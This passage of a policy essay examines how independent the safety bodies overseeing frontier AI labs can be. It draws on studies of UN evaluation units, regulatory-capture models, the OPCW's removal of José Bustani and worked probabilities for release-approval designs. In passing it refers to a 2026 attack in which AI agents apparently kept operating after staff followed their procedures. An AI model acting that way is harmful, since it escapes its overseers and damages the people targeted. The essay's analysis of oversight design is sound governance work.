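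Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the "seemingly unilateral" decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it. His objection depends partly on who at OpenAI decided. If the committee blocked the release against management's wishes, a body with a duty to the public used its veto. If Jain's team and Altman decided by themselves, the episode shows only that OpenAI's managers were cautious in this case.

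The same uncertainty affects all the decisions of August and September, because outsiders cannot tell whether the committee ordered a pause, approved it or read about it afterwards. Management also had its own reasons to be careful. The attack had embarrassed the company, another one might have brought new laws or lawsuits, and customers were watching. Since management and the committee were both under pressure to be cautious, even a committee controlled by management would have looked independent. The harder case would be a month in which a rival had just released a better model, investors were expecting a launch, and the committee's test results were ambiguous.

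Outsiders could settle much of this if they knew when the committee saw the test results, what it recommended, and whether management had already decided. Nobody outside OpenAI has yet obtained a record of the committee's decisions comparable to the record of the European Banking Authority's votes on Danske Bank. The California conditions require OpenAI to publish an annual report on its mission, with the first due around the end of October 2026, and Not For Private Gain has asked the company to include when and how the committee used its powers. OpenAI could do so without disclosing commercially sensitive details.

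### Evaluators inside the labs

OpenAI let two outside AI safety research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, study the agents' behaviour in the July attack. They published their own report on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's, giving the public a second account of what the models did. But OpenAI invited them only after the damage was done, and they did not examine the directors' conduct.

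Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the rival lab Anthropic, proposed more permanent measures on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted third-party evaluators to work inside AI companies, the industry to coordinate on the pace of progress, and countries to cooperate. Anthropic committed to having the evaluators without waiting for its competitors. The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed with the call to slow down and pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment.

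Embedded evaluators could fix the weakest part of OpenAI's present arrangement, which is the committee's reliance on managers to notice what is important. An outsider working beside the research teams might have heard about the message board in May and told the committee. CERN's safety staff work similarly closely with researchers, but they are employed under the Director-General.

Whether embedded evaluators would be any freer depends on who selects them, who pays them and who can remove them, none of which is clear yet. Both companies made their promises voluntarily, so each presumably keeps all three powers unless it transfers them. An evaluator whose access the company can end has a reason to soften criticism, even if the company never threatens to end it. One remedy at OpenAI would be to let the committee choose the evaluators and receive their reports directly, although the directors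 who sit on both boards would then be choosing the company's inspectors.

### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on what they called super intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding", as NDTV Profit reported.

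OpenAI already has the board committee. The external auditor could add more, because auditors usually have staff and can demand documents, and the committee seems to need both. But in ordinary company audits, the client picks and pays the auditor and can replace it the next year. AI companies will probably have the same powers over their auditors unless the government's overseer takes over those powers. An auditor of internal controls may also check only whether a company follows its own rules. In June 2026, such an audit could have found that OpenAI's on-call staff had followed their procedures, even though the agents were still at work.

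Gizmodo reported that on 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". It is unclear whether that role includes overseeing the accord. If it does, the president, who has rejected stronger rules for AI, will be able to dismiss the person supervising the auditors at any time.

Both promises were only weeks old in early October, too new to have been tested by an unwelcome finding. A company that regretted either could presumably withdraw it and accept the bad publicity. OpenAI cannot leave its agreement with California so easily, because the memorandum ends only if the attorney general consents in writing.

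## What larger studies show about who controls oversight bodies

One stubborn chairman or one scandal can determine whether a single institution turns out well or badly. Such accidents matter less when political scientists compare larger numbers of oversight bodies. Their work can help test a suspicion raised by the World Bank Group's private-sector watchdog, that making a safety authority more independent of one overseer only gives another more influence over it. If so, bodies that are more independent of member states should be more influenced by management or by the industry they regulate.

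These studies deal mainly with national regulators and with evaluation units, the offices inside international organisations that report on whether programmes worked. None of them covers a body that approves dangerous technology. An evaluation unit cannot stop a programme, but it judges the organisation it belongs to, and a programme can lose its funding because of a bad report.

### Who holds the levers in 24 UN organisations

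Eckhard and Jankauskas (2019), in *The politics of evaluation in international organizations*, asked who was in a position to influence the evaluation units of 24 United Nations bodies. Their data came from the UN's Joint Inspection Unit, an external oversight body, which had surveyed and interviewed officials in 2013 and 2014. For each organisation they recorded whether member states or management controlled four things:

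- the unit's programme of work
- its resources, meaning its budget and the appointment of its head, which counted for half each
- first sight of its reports
- informal access to the evaluators

Management had more influence than member states in 14 of the 24 organisations and less in eight. Influence was evenly split in the other two. Management controlled the budget in 20. Member states held all four resources at the UN Development Programme, while management held all four at the UN refugee agency.

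As Eckhard and Jankauskas point out, these figures describe potential influence, which may never have been used. They also don't cover dismissal, which mattered a good deal in the design of the Inspection Panel.

A bigger problem is that the scoring cannot show whether protecting a unit from capture by one overseer merely exposes it to capture by the other, because it always counts a unit that is far from one as close to the other. Each item goes to either the member states or management. If the states do not approve the work programme, management gets the point, even where the evaluators write the programme themselves. A stand-alone unit counts as accessible to member states, although it might keep both sides at a distance.

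### Whom evaluators think they work for

Eckhard and Jankauskas (2020) studied how evaluation units behave in *Explaining the political use of evaluation in international organizations*. They expected the units to favour whoever controlled their budget, staff and agenda. The article is also a chapter of Jankauskas's dissertation, *Delegation and Stewardship in International Organizations* (2021).

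The researchers read the evaluation policies of nine UN organisations and sorted the organisations by who controlled their evaluation units. Member states controlled the units at the International Labour Organization, the UN Development Programme and UNICEF. Management controlled them at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the International Organization for Migration and the UN refugee agency. Member states and management shared control at the UN Environment Programme, UNESCO and the World Health Organization. The researchers then picked two organisations at random from each group and kept their names confidential so that interviewees could speak freely.

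The researchers carried out 35 interviews in 2018 and 2019 with heads of evaluation units, national representatives and senior managers. They asked general questions about evaluation rather than directly about politics, and coded 236 statements from the answers. The table shows whom the evaluators described as their main sponsor or user.

| Who controls the unit | Organisation | Statements pointing to member states | Statements pointing to management |
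|---|---|---|---|
| Member states | 1 | 79% | 21% |
| Member states | 2 | 93% | 7% |
| Management | 3 | 14% | 86% |
| Management | 4 | 0% | 100% |
| Shared | 5 | 42% | 58% |
| Shared | 6 | 53% | 47% |

The interviews give some context for the percentages. In one organisation where the states were in control, management tried to change the evaluation policy and failed because the states backed the evaluation unit. In one where management was in control, the head of evaluation described colleagues as "kind of a family" and thought the member states wanted the director-general to have some freedom.

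Use of the reports followed a similar pattern. Where member states controlled the unit, their representatives used its findings to keep management in check and to argue with one another, and tended to pick findings that suited their national positions. Where management controlled it, management used evaluations to steer distant offices, raise money and justify past mistakes. An official at one such organisation claimed that it would blame outside factors in its reports before admitting a mistake of its own. Where control was shared, both sides used the reports for their own purposes.

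This study is the best comparative evidence that influence depends on who controls the levers, but its findings should be read cautiously. A unit head who reports to the member states will naturally describe them as the main users, so that answer is partly a description of the job. The percentages also seem to come from one unit head per organisation. The scoring again counts a unit's approval of its own agenda as management control, so the study could hardly have found a unit independent of both member states and management.

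Eckhard and Jankauskas do not claim that the reports were biased. An overseer can use an honest report for political ends. Capture would require the findings to change, and the interviews could not establish whether they did.

### A million sentences

Eckhard, Jankauskas and Leuschner, in *Institutional design and biases in evaluation reports by international organizations* (2024), looked for bias in 1,082 evaluation reports that nine UN organisations published between 2012 and 2020. A language model classified nearly a million sentences as positive, negative or neutral, with 89% accuracy. The researchers then calculated what share of the non-neutral sentences was positive, concentrating on the executive summaries because busy officials often read nothing else.

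If control by management leads to flattering reports, the share should be higher where management holds the levers. It was 54% in those organisations and 51% where member states held them. After allowing for other differences, such as the organisation's size and the kind of activity under review, the gap turned round. Reports under management control were now 3 percentage points *less* positive, with a standard error of 3.8 points. That gives a 95% range of roughly

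−3 ± 1.96 × 3.8, or from about 10 points less positive to 4 points more positive.

Eckhard and colleagues found no sign that it matters which side controls the unit, but their data could not rule out a moderate effect. Control varies between organisations, not within them, and there were only three organisations in each group. Having a thousand reports does not make up for so few organisations.

They found a clearer difference depending on who ordered the evaluation. Sometimes the central evaluation unit does, and sometimes the office running the programme orders a review of its own work. Summaries of evaluations ordered by the programme office were 55% positive, against 46% for those ordered by the central unit. The gap was still 9 points after controlling for fixed differences between organisations and between years, which means five or six more favourable sentences in a typical summary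 of about 60. It shrank to about 5 points with a longer list of controls that left out fixed differences between organisations.

The offices may have ordered reviews of projects that were going well, in which case some of the extra praise was deserved. The researchers controlled for the type of activity, but they had no independent measure of how well each project had gone. Still, their explanation is plausible, since surveys in several countries have found that people often press evaluators to make results look better.

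For a joint AI lab, this suggests that the development team should not commission the tests of its own model. A separate testing unit might resist pressure from that team even if both answered to the director-general, which is roughly CERN's arrangement for radiation. But the study is a poor guide to cases where the director-general also wants the model released, because a director-general would probably care much more about a frontier model than about one project review among hundreds.

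The study is also better at detecting pressure from management than from states, because management usually wants praise. A government may want a gentle report on one programme and a harsh one on another, and the two would cancel out in an average. The tone of a safety authority's report would matter less than whether it mentioned a fault that should stop a release.

### Rules on paper and independence in practice

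All of these studies start with formal rules, such as who signs the budget. Formal independence means the protections that a law or statute gives a body. Independence in practice means that the body makes its decisions without deferring to the people it is supposed to be independent of. A body can have formal independence without independence in practice, as happened when regulators with a legal duty of independence voted on Danske Bank.

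*De facto independence after delegation* (Maggetti 2007) examines how the formal independence of national regulatory agencies, meaning their legal protections, relates to their independence in practice. It uses fuzzy-set analysis, which scores each case between 0 and 1 for how fully it has some property. In the simplest form of this analysis, formal independence is *sufficient* for independence in practice if no agency scores higher on the first than on the second. It is *necessary* if no agency scores higher on the second than on the first. An agency with 0.9 for formal independence and 0.4 for independence in practice would count against sufficiency, and one with 0.3 and 0.8 would count against necessity.

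According to Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, formal independence is neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. Some regulators with strong legal protection give way to pressure, and others stay independent without it. Legal protection is still worth having, but reading a joint lab's statutes or filling in a table of the five levers cannot settle whether its safety authority is independent.

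Gilardi and Maggetti consider a regulator's independence from politicians separately from its independence from the regulated industry, which corresponds to a joint lab's management. A regulator can score well or badly on both, so this approach is much better for studying whether capture shifts from one group to another than a single scale with member states at one end and management at the other.

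*Regulation after delegation* examines how independent regulators in Europe relate to elected politicians and to the companies they supervise. Thatcher found that the regulators were considerably insulated from politicians, in that parties had limited influence over appointments and members kept their posts. Their senior staff mostly did not come from the supervised companies or leave to join them, and in some countries regulators and companies often fought in court. The evidence on merger control was less reassuring, and Thatcher calls the evidence on business mixed. Even so, it suggests that a body can gain distance from one side without losing all of its distance from the other. Separate careers for regulators and company staff may have helped, but a joint AI lab would find these hard to arrange because so few people outside the AI companies understand frontier models.

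A regulator's independence in practice can also change while the institution stays in place. *National de-delegation in multi-level settings* (Rangoni and Thatcher, 2022) describes how national politicians in Europe gave regulators significant powers over markets such as energy and communications, and later politicised those regulators. Even if a joint lab's founders wrote a sound statute, a later council that no longer wanted an independent safety authority could therefore undermine its independence.

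### Depending on one powerful member

Jankauskas's dissertation also includes a study, written with Tim Heinkelmann-Wild, of how the managements of international organisations responded when the first Trump administration attacked them or their policies. It classifies 32 responses as adversarial or conciliatory. One of the conditions it tests is whether the organisation depended on the United States.

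Where there was no such dependence, 9 of 10 responses were adversarial, compared with only 4 of 22 where there was. These were whole organisations, not watchdogs inside them, but a safety authority that relied on one member for money or computing power would presumably have much the same reason to avoid adversarial responses.

Three of the four exceptions came from the IAEA, which inspects nuclear sites and so resembles a safety authority more than most of the others do. It contradicted President Trump by reporting that Iran was complying with the 2015 nuclear deal. Inspectors may be harder to intimidate when they have measurements to cite and a reputation that depends on accuracy. But all three responses came from one agency and concerned one dispute, so they amount to little more than one case.

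### Whose autonomy?

Eckhard and colleagues cite work by Dan Honig and by Thomas Sommerer and colleagues for the view that international organisations with wide delegated powers perform better than those that states control tightly. To account for this in their own analysis, they used measures of performance and of autonomy in practice from Ranjit Lall's 2017 article *Beyond Institutional Design*.

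The autonomy in question belongs to the organisation, and so mostly to its management, which makes this a weak argument for keeping a joint AI lab's council at a distance from the safety authority. A director-general who is free of interference from twelve governments may run a more effective lab but may also find it easier to overrule the testers. Good performance is also different from good oversight. Lall's performance measure averages ratings by donor governments such as Britain and Australia, which may rate an organisation highly for delivering what they paid for.

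### Trust may come first

Nobody assigned these arrangements at random. Member states might let management control the evaluation unit because they already trust management, and the friendly relations that researchers later observe would then be a cause of the arrangement rather than an effect.

Jankauskas offers some evidence that this happens. Drawing on documents and interviews with national representatives and staff, he concludes that member states trust the management of the World Food Programme and supervise it lightly and informally, while management tries to find solutions that suit the members as a whole. He also finds that states use similar formal controls very differently across organisations, depending on how much they trust the people in charge. If he is right, some of what looks like capture by management in the interviews may be a relationship that all sides are content with,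 though it might also be one in which nobody is checking very hard.

The interviews cannot distinguish between these possibilities because they describe each organisation at only one moment. The 2019 study found influence at the IAEA evenly divided, whereas the 2020 study classified the agency as controlled by management, perhaps because the rules had changed since 2014 or because the researchers scored them differently. A stronger test would follow many watchdogs before and after a change of overseer, such as the one at the IFC's watchdog in 2021, and check whether their findings changed as well as their loyalties.

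## Whether mixed designs escape the trade-off

Member states and management shared control of some UN evaluation units, but the studies of those units could not show whether sharing control led to better judgements. Supporters of mixed designs hope that such a design will stop an unsafe release even when one overseer wants to go ahead. A small calculation shows when this should work.

### Two approvals instead of one

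Suppose the imaginary twelve-country lab needs two approvals before a release, one from its council and one from a safety officer nominated by management. The numbers here are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

If a model is unsafe, the council wrongly approves it with probability 0.20, and the nominee does so with probability 0.30. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that both approve is

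0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06

If a model is safe, the council wrongly blocks it with probability 0.10 and the nominee with probability 0.05. A safe model has to get past both of them, so the chance of a wrongful block is

1 − (0.90 × 0.95) = 0.145

Requiring the second approval as well as the council's cuts wrongful approvals from 20 to 6 per 100 unsafe models, but raises wrongful blocks from 10 to between 14 and 15 per 100 safe models. If either approval were enough, wrongful approvals would rise to 44 per 100 unsafe models and wrongful blocks would fall to 0.5 per 100 safe models. A lab could end up with that rule by accident if management could choose which of the two approvals to seek.

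Laffont (2000), in *Multiregulation and Development*, a preliminary paper on regulation in poor countries, gives a condition for choosing between the two rules, based on work by the economists Sah and Stiglitz. Let *ν* be the share of proposals that are good, *W* the gain from accepting a good one, and *V* the harm from accepting a bad one. Each approver accepts a bad proposal with probability *p*₁ and rejects a good one with probability *p*₂. Requiring both approvals is better than requiring either if

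(1 − *ν*) *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *V* > *ν* *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) *W*

The rules give different results only when the two approvers disagree. The left side measures the harm the stricter rule prevents in those cases, and the right side measures the gain it gives up. The stricter rule therefore suits decisions where bad proposals are common and mistakes do great harm. Laffont gives public health and security as examples. He also finds, under some assumptions, that the stricter rule's advantage shrinks as the approvers' judgement gets worse. This matters for frontier AI because the tests are still immature, and two bodies might block many safe models between them.

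### One event that moves both approvers

The figure of 0.06 depends on the mistakes being independent. Now suppose that with probability 0.10 a common pressure, such as a rival's stronger model, makes both the council and the nominee approve whatever the tests found. Each one's overall error rate stays the same, so each must err less often the rest of the time:

- Council: (0.20 − 0.10) / 0.90 = 0.111
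- Nominee: (0.30 − 0.10) / 0.90 = 0.222

The chance that both approve an unsafe model is now

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.111 × 0.222 = 0.122

This shared pressure has doubled the rate of wrongful approvals, even though the council's record and the nominee's record each look unchanged when checked separately.

Adding another approver who is under the same pressure helps very little. In one case out of ten, everyone under that pressure approves, so even ten such approvers could not bring the rate of wrongful approvals below 0.10. If the lab instead adds an inspector who is free of the pressure and wrongly approves unsafe models with probability 0.20, the rate falls to 0.122 × 0.20 = 0.024. If the inspector also wrongly blocks safe models with probability 0.10, the rate of wrongful blocks rises to about 0.23.

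| Who must approve | Unsafe models wrongly approved | Safe models wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Council alone | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| Council and nominee, independent mistakes | 0.060 | 0.145 |
| Council and nominee, common pressure | 0.122 | 0.144 |
| The same two and an inspector under the same pressure | 0.102 | 0.228 |
| The same two and an inspector free of the pressure | 0.024 | 0.230 |

(The pressure occasionally pushes a safe model through as well, which is why wrongful blocks fall slightly in the third row.)

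The inspectors in the last two rows block nearly the same number of models but provide very different benefits. If one model in ten is unsafe, adding the inspector who is free from pressure is worthwhile when a wrongful approval does more than about 8 times the harm of a wrongful block. For the inspector under pressure, the threshold is about 38 times.

A mixed design can't remove the trade-off between the two errors, but it can let the lab reduce one with a smaller increase in the other, provided that someone with a veto is free of the influences acting on the other approvers. Those influences need not be political, since three honest approvers who rely on the same flawed test will tend to make the same mistake.

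### Regulators who can be bought

The calculation treats bias as something that happens to an approver. Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, studied regulators who might make a deal with the firm they supervise. They concluded that splitting supervision between several regulators can make such deals harder and leave society better off.

Laffont's 2000 paper illustrates this with a closely related model, written with Mathieu Meleu. A government pays a monopoly to provide a service. The firm can collect extra profit if its costs are low and the government doesn't know it. The government therefore hires a regulator, who sometimes finds proof that costs are low. The firm would give up as much as its entire extra profit to keep that proof hidden. To keep the regulator honest, the government must offer a reward worth at least as much as the bribe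 for reporting the proof.

When two regulators each have one source of evidence, a regulator who finds proof doesn't know whether the other has found it too. If the other has and reports it, the first regulator's silence is worth nothing to the firm and earns no bribe. Each regulator therefore expects less from a corrupt deal, and the government can keep both honest for less money.

Suppose each source reveals a low-cost firm half the time, independently of the other. A single regulator with both sources would find proof in three cases out of four, and the government would have to pay the full reward each time. With two regulators, the expected cost would be the same as paying the full reward in only two cases out of four. The saving comes from the case in which both regulators find proof.

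If the two regulators' evidence always agreed, separation would remove the bribery problem entirely in this model. This is consistent with the worked example, where agreement between approvers was dangerous because the council and the nominee were under the same pressure. Together, the two results suggest that a joint lab's approvers should see the same test results but depend on different people.

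The model needs several assumptions that a joint lab might not satisfy:

- **The regulators do not collude with each other.** Laffont calls this the major weakness of such arguments. If the regulators know each other's findings before they decide whether to take a bribe, they can coordinate and the whole saving disappears. He also warns that regulators who supervise one another can easily exchange favours, which the Danske Bank vote makes easy to believe.
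- **The evidence is clear.** A regulator in the model can hide proof but not dispute what it means. A tester who wanted to please management could simply interpret an ambiguous result generously.
- **Somebody honest is in charge.** The government in the model wants the best for society and sets the rewards. In a joint lab that role would fall to the council, whose members may be the source of the pressure. Estache and Martimort, in *Politics, transaction costs, and the design of regulatory institutions*, argue for treating a government as many bodies with different constituencies, which describes a council of twelve states even better.

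Separation also costs money and makes coordination harder. A joint lab would have to pay for two teams of scarce experts and give both enough computing time to test a frontier model properly.

*Does the Separation of Regulatory Powers Reduce the Threat of Capture?* examines how investors reacted when the United States split its maritime regulator into two agencies. It finds strong evidence that they expected the split to hurt ocean shipping companies, and some evidence that exporting industries gained. These findings fit Laffont and Martimort's prediction, but they cover only one reorganisation and reflect investors' expectations rather than what the two agencies later did.

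Laffont describes another reason for separation, from work by Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole. If one office must look for arguments both for and against a project, and is rewarded only when its evidence leads to a decision, it has little reason to look for a second argument that would cancel out the first. Two offices with opposite tasks will search harder. A joint lab could apply this by having management make the case for release and asking the testers only to look for reasons against it.

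### The removal of José Bustani

All of this assumes that the people who say no will keep their jobs. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects countries to check that they obey the treaty banning chemical weapons, shows how quickly a majority of governments can remove such people. Its council is the Conference of the States Parties, in which every member country can vote. A smaller Executive Council recommends candidates for Director-General.

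José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the first Director-General in May 1997. In 2000 the members reappointed him by acclamation for a second term, due to end in May 2005. He ran the whole organisation, so in one sense he was management, but he also resembled the head of a safety authority because the organisation's job was to inspect its own member states.

He seemed well protected, because the treaty forbids the Director-General and the inspectors to take instructions from any government and has no procedure for dismissing a Director-General. According to the OPCW's *Note by the Director-General* (2002), the organisation's legal adviser concluded in March 2002 that nobody could remove him before his term ended.

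The United States had started trying to remove Bustani in late January. It first asked Brazil for help and then asked him to resign. On 21 March it put a no-confidence motion to the Executive Council. The motion needed the support of two-thirds of all Council members and failed, with 17 in favour, five against and 18 abstaining.

The United States then called a special session of the full Conference, which met in April. Brugger's *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative* (2002) reports that removal there needed two-thirds of the states attending and voting. On 22 April, 48 states voted to dismiss Bustani, seven voted against and 43 abstained. The abstentions did not count, so the motion passed with 87% of the votes. CBS News' *Chem Weapons Regulator Out* reports that the organisation had 145 members, so only about a third voted for dismissal. Under the Executive Council's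 rule, the motion would have needed 97 votes.

Money probably influenced the vote. The United States paid 22% of the OPCW's budget, and an OPCW official told Brugger that the United States had implicitly threatened to withhold the rest of its dues if Bustani stayed. The Christian Science Monitor's *US diplomatic might irks nations* quotes an official from an abstaining country who called this blackmail. After the vote, a senior American official was confident that the United States would soon pay what it owed for 2002.

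Washington's case against Bustani was that he had managed finances poorly, damaged staff morale, and offered his inspectors for work in Iraq against members' wishes. The organisation could afford only 55% of its planned inspections that year, which Bustani blamed on members giving it too little money. In February 2001, the British ambassador and other large contributors had already objected to his cuts in inspections, according to Hansard (2002), the record of the British parliament.

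Bustani said that he had lost his job for being too independent. The Acronym Institute (2002) noted that he had encouraged countries such as Iraq to join the treaty, and later coverage in the Sun Journal connected his removal with American plans for war there. The published record does not settle which motive mattered most. The governing body did not have to settle it either, because it could dismiss him by vote without a hearing before anyone neutral.

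### What the tribunal could repair

Bustani took his case to the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies. The OPCW argued that his removal was a political decision, which the tribunal had no power to review. The tribunal rejected this argument in *Judgment No. 2232* (July 2003), holding that ending an official's appointment early is an administrative decision, even when the reasons are political.

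The tribunal ruled that the independence of international officials is essential to the organisations they serve. Member states could not have "unfettered discretion" to dismiss a Director-General, because that would expose officials to pressure and political change. Grave misconduct might exceptionally justify dismissal, but only after the official had a chance to present a defence before an independent and impartial body. The tribunal did not decide whether the American accusations were true.

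It set the dismissal aside and awarded Bustani his pay up to May 2005, plus €50,000 in damages and €5,000 in costs. He had not asked for his job back. In July 2002, the members had already chosen Rogelio Pfirter of Argentina to replace him (Gordon 2002, *New OPCW Head Appointed*).

The ruling came almost 15 months after the vote, so it compensated Bustani but did not protect his independence while he was in office. For a joint AI lab, even a much faster court could be too late, because a council could dismiss the head of testing on Monday and release the model on Friday. The founding treaty would have to let the head stay in office until a tribunal had ruled, or at least keep any stop the head had ordered in force after a dismissal. It should also count votes for dismissal as a share of all members, so that abstentions do not make dismissal easier.

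### Overrides and missing information

A council that can easily override the inspector's findings does not need to dismiss anyone. Suppose that, in the worked example, a simple majority of the council can overrule the inspector. Under the common pressure, the council wants to approve and will overrule the inspector. Even if it does so at no other time, wrongful approvals rise from 0.024 to 0.104, which removes most of the inspector's benefit. An override also does not require disputing the facts. In 2026, the World Bank Group's directors set aside their watchdog's finding on Cambodia without doing so.

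Relying on the lab for information can do similar damage without anyone noticing. Suppose that for one unsafe model in twenty, the lab's test file leaves out the result that would have revealed the danger. If the council, the nominee and the inspector all work from that file, all three may approve in good faith, and the rate of wrongful approvals cannot fall below 0.05, twice what the inspector was supposed to achieve. This can happen even if management hides nothing. OpenAI's managers, for example, misunderstood the warnings before the attack on Hugging Face.

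### Four ways to divide control

The table compares four mixed designs by the levers they divide and the errors they are likely to produce. The entries on errors are judgements based on the worked example and the earlier cases, not measurements.

| Design | Levers it divides | Levers it may leave to one side | Wrongful approvals | Wrongful blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council and management's nominee must both approve | Final say | Appointment, dismissal, budget, access to information | Fewer, but no fewer than common pressure causes | More |
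| Several parties appoint the members of one safety authority | Appointment, and dismissal if the treaty says so | Budget, access to information, final say | Fewer if most members are outside the pressure | Fewer, if members decide by majority |
| Unit inside the lab, regulator outside it | Potentially all five | Access to information, if the regulator relies on the unit | Few, if the regulator's government is outside the pressure | More, and probably longer |
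| Safety authority's stop stands unless a public supermajority of the council overturns it | Final say | Appointment, dismissal, budget, access to information | Few, unless the pressure reaches most governments | More, but the council can correct some |

### Dual approval

Requiring approval from both the council and a management nominee is easy to write into a treaty. It works best against ordinary mistakes and the private interests of one side. If management wants to avoid a delay and the member states don't care about the date, the council can judge the evidence impartially.

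Common pressure on both approvers weakens the second approval just when the lab most needs it, and each approver may be more lenient because the other will also check. These are serious objections, but in the worked example the second approval still reduces wrongful approvals from 0.20 to 0.122, a fall of almost 40%. Somebody must also ensure that management submits every model, since Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without review by the board it shared with OpenAI.

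Either approver could also use its power to bargain. A government with enough votes in the council could delay a safe model until the lab gave that country's companies better access. The treaty could require whoever blocks a release to give a safety reason in writing and to reconsider once the lab has dealt with it. This would prevent unexplained delays, though a clever government could still find a plausible reason for one.

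### Split appointments

A lab could instead have one safety authority with members chosen by different parties. AMLA, the EU's anti-money-laundering agency, has a similar arrangement in which several EU institutions must agree on each full-time member of its Executive Board.

A panel that decides by majority has an advantage over dual approval. Suppose three members each wrongly approve an unsafe model with probability 0.20 and wrongly block a safe one with probability 0.10, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least two of them wrongly approve is

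3 × 0.20² × 0.80 + 0.20³ = 0.104

The same calculation gives a wrongful block rate of 0.028. Both errors are lower than they would be with one member deciding alone.

Common pressure weakens this result in a different way. If two of the three members are under pressure, they outvote the third. A majority panel therefore needs most of its members to be free of the pressure, whereas a rule requiring unanimous approval needs only one.

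The main danger is that members will act as delegates of whoever appointed them. Management's appointee would argue for speed, each government's appointee would protect that country's industry, and members would trade votes. Giving each party its own seats encourages this. It would be better for one party to nominate candidates and another to confirm them, so that every member needs support from both. Single terms, like those on the World Bank's Inspection Panel, would also help. Members might still favour old colleagues, but they would have less to gain from it because they could not be reappointed.

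The panel also needs its own money and staff. If even a balanced panel had to ask the director-general for computing time, he or she could limit the evidence it used to form its opinions.

### A unit inside and a regulator outside

This design would put testers inside the lab, like CERN's safety staff, and add an outside regulator like the French one that stopped work at ITER. The regulator would appoint its own staff, pay them from a budget that the lab could not control, and decide on releases.

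A design with a safety unit inside the lab and a regulator outside it comes closest to the recommendation drawn from the model of separate regulators, because both bodies can see the same evidence while answering to different people. But the regulator has to see the evidence for itself, because if the inside unit chooses what to pass on, management can influence both bodies by influencing that unit. The regulator would need direct access to the AI model and its training records, and the right to repeat tests without warning. Staff in the inside unit would also need permission to report to the regulator without going through their managers.

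Other member states could object to the regulator's nationality, because if a rival's breakthrough alarms the host government too, its regulator is under the same pressure as they are.

The host country's regulator would be harder to pressure if it had a fixed budget, published the reasons for its decisions, and had commissioners whom the government could not dismiss. Other members could also send observers to check that it treated the lab fairly. Even with these protections, the regulator would still care about its own country's security, so the design depends unusually heavily on the choice of host. The process would also be slow, because two sets of testers would each have to be satisfied.

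### A stop that only a supermajority can lift

In the last design, a release needs the safety authority's approval, but the council may overturn a refusal by a supermajority. The council must vote in public and publish its reasons. This makes the authority much more than an adviser while still letting the member states correct a serious mistake.

In the worked example, with the inspector as the safety authority, suppose the council can reach a supermajority in one case out of four when the common pressure arises. Wrongful approvals are about 0.044, compared with 0.104 under a simple-majority override. If the council also reverses the inspector's decision in half of the cases where the inspector alone has blocked a safe model, wrongful blocks fall from 0.23 to about 0.19.

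The estimate of one case in four may be much too optimistic. A supermajority is easiest to assemble when nearly every government wants the same thing, as they might after a rival's announcement. Publicity may not deter them. The motion to dismiss Bustani got 48 votes even though the vote was by roll call (OPCW, 2002).

Several rules would make an override harder without making it impossible. The threshold could be two-thirds of all twelve members, so that an override would need eight votes however many governments abstained. If the threshold were two-thirds of the votes cast, six would be enough when four governments abstained. Each country should have one vote on an override, because weighted voting like that in Forethought's proposal could give one large member most of the votes it needed. A one-month waiting period would let some alarms fade and give the testers time to explain their finding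 to the public. These rules would not stop twelve governments determined to override, and probably no treaty provision could.

The council must also be unable to get around the rule by using its other powers. If overturning a finding takes eight votes but dismissing the person who made it takes only seven, a frustrated majority will choose dismissal. The same problem arises if cutting the authority's budget halfway through a test takes fewer votes than overturning a finding.

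Some people would prefer a veto that no government could lift, which would keep wrongful approvals at the inspector's rate of 0.024 under common pressure. But opponents could fairly say that the body holding such a veto would be accountable to no one. Carrigan and Poole (2015), writing about how governments structure regulators, list weaker public accountability, less transparency and capture by the regulated industry among the possible drawbacks of independence. Capture would be a danger in a joint lab, because testers who no longer had to listen to governments would still work every day with the lab's engineers and might want jobs there later.

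Defenders of an absolute veto can reply that a body may be answerable even if nobody can reverse its decisions. The authority could be required to publish its reasons, appear before the council, and let outside experts check its methods. An independent tribunal could remove members for misconduct. Most people accept something similar from a country's highest court. But courts usually apply laws written by others and can draw on long traditions, whereas a frontier AI authority would have to develop many of its standards itself. An honest mistake in those standards could block useful models for years, and the countries paying for the lab would have no remedy.

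The supermajority rule answers this charge better, because the states can still make the final decision and must take responsibility when they do. They can also have good reason to restrict themselves. Laffont gives the example of a government that knows it will be tempted to allow a harmful merger, so it hands the decision to a competition agency in advance. He adds that this works only if the agency's members have a reason to defend competition. Similarly, twelve governments might agree in January, before they know which model will be in dispute, that an ordinary vote in March should not be enough to approve it.
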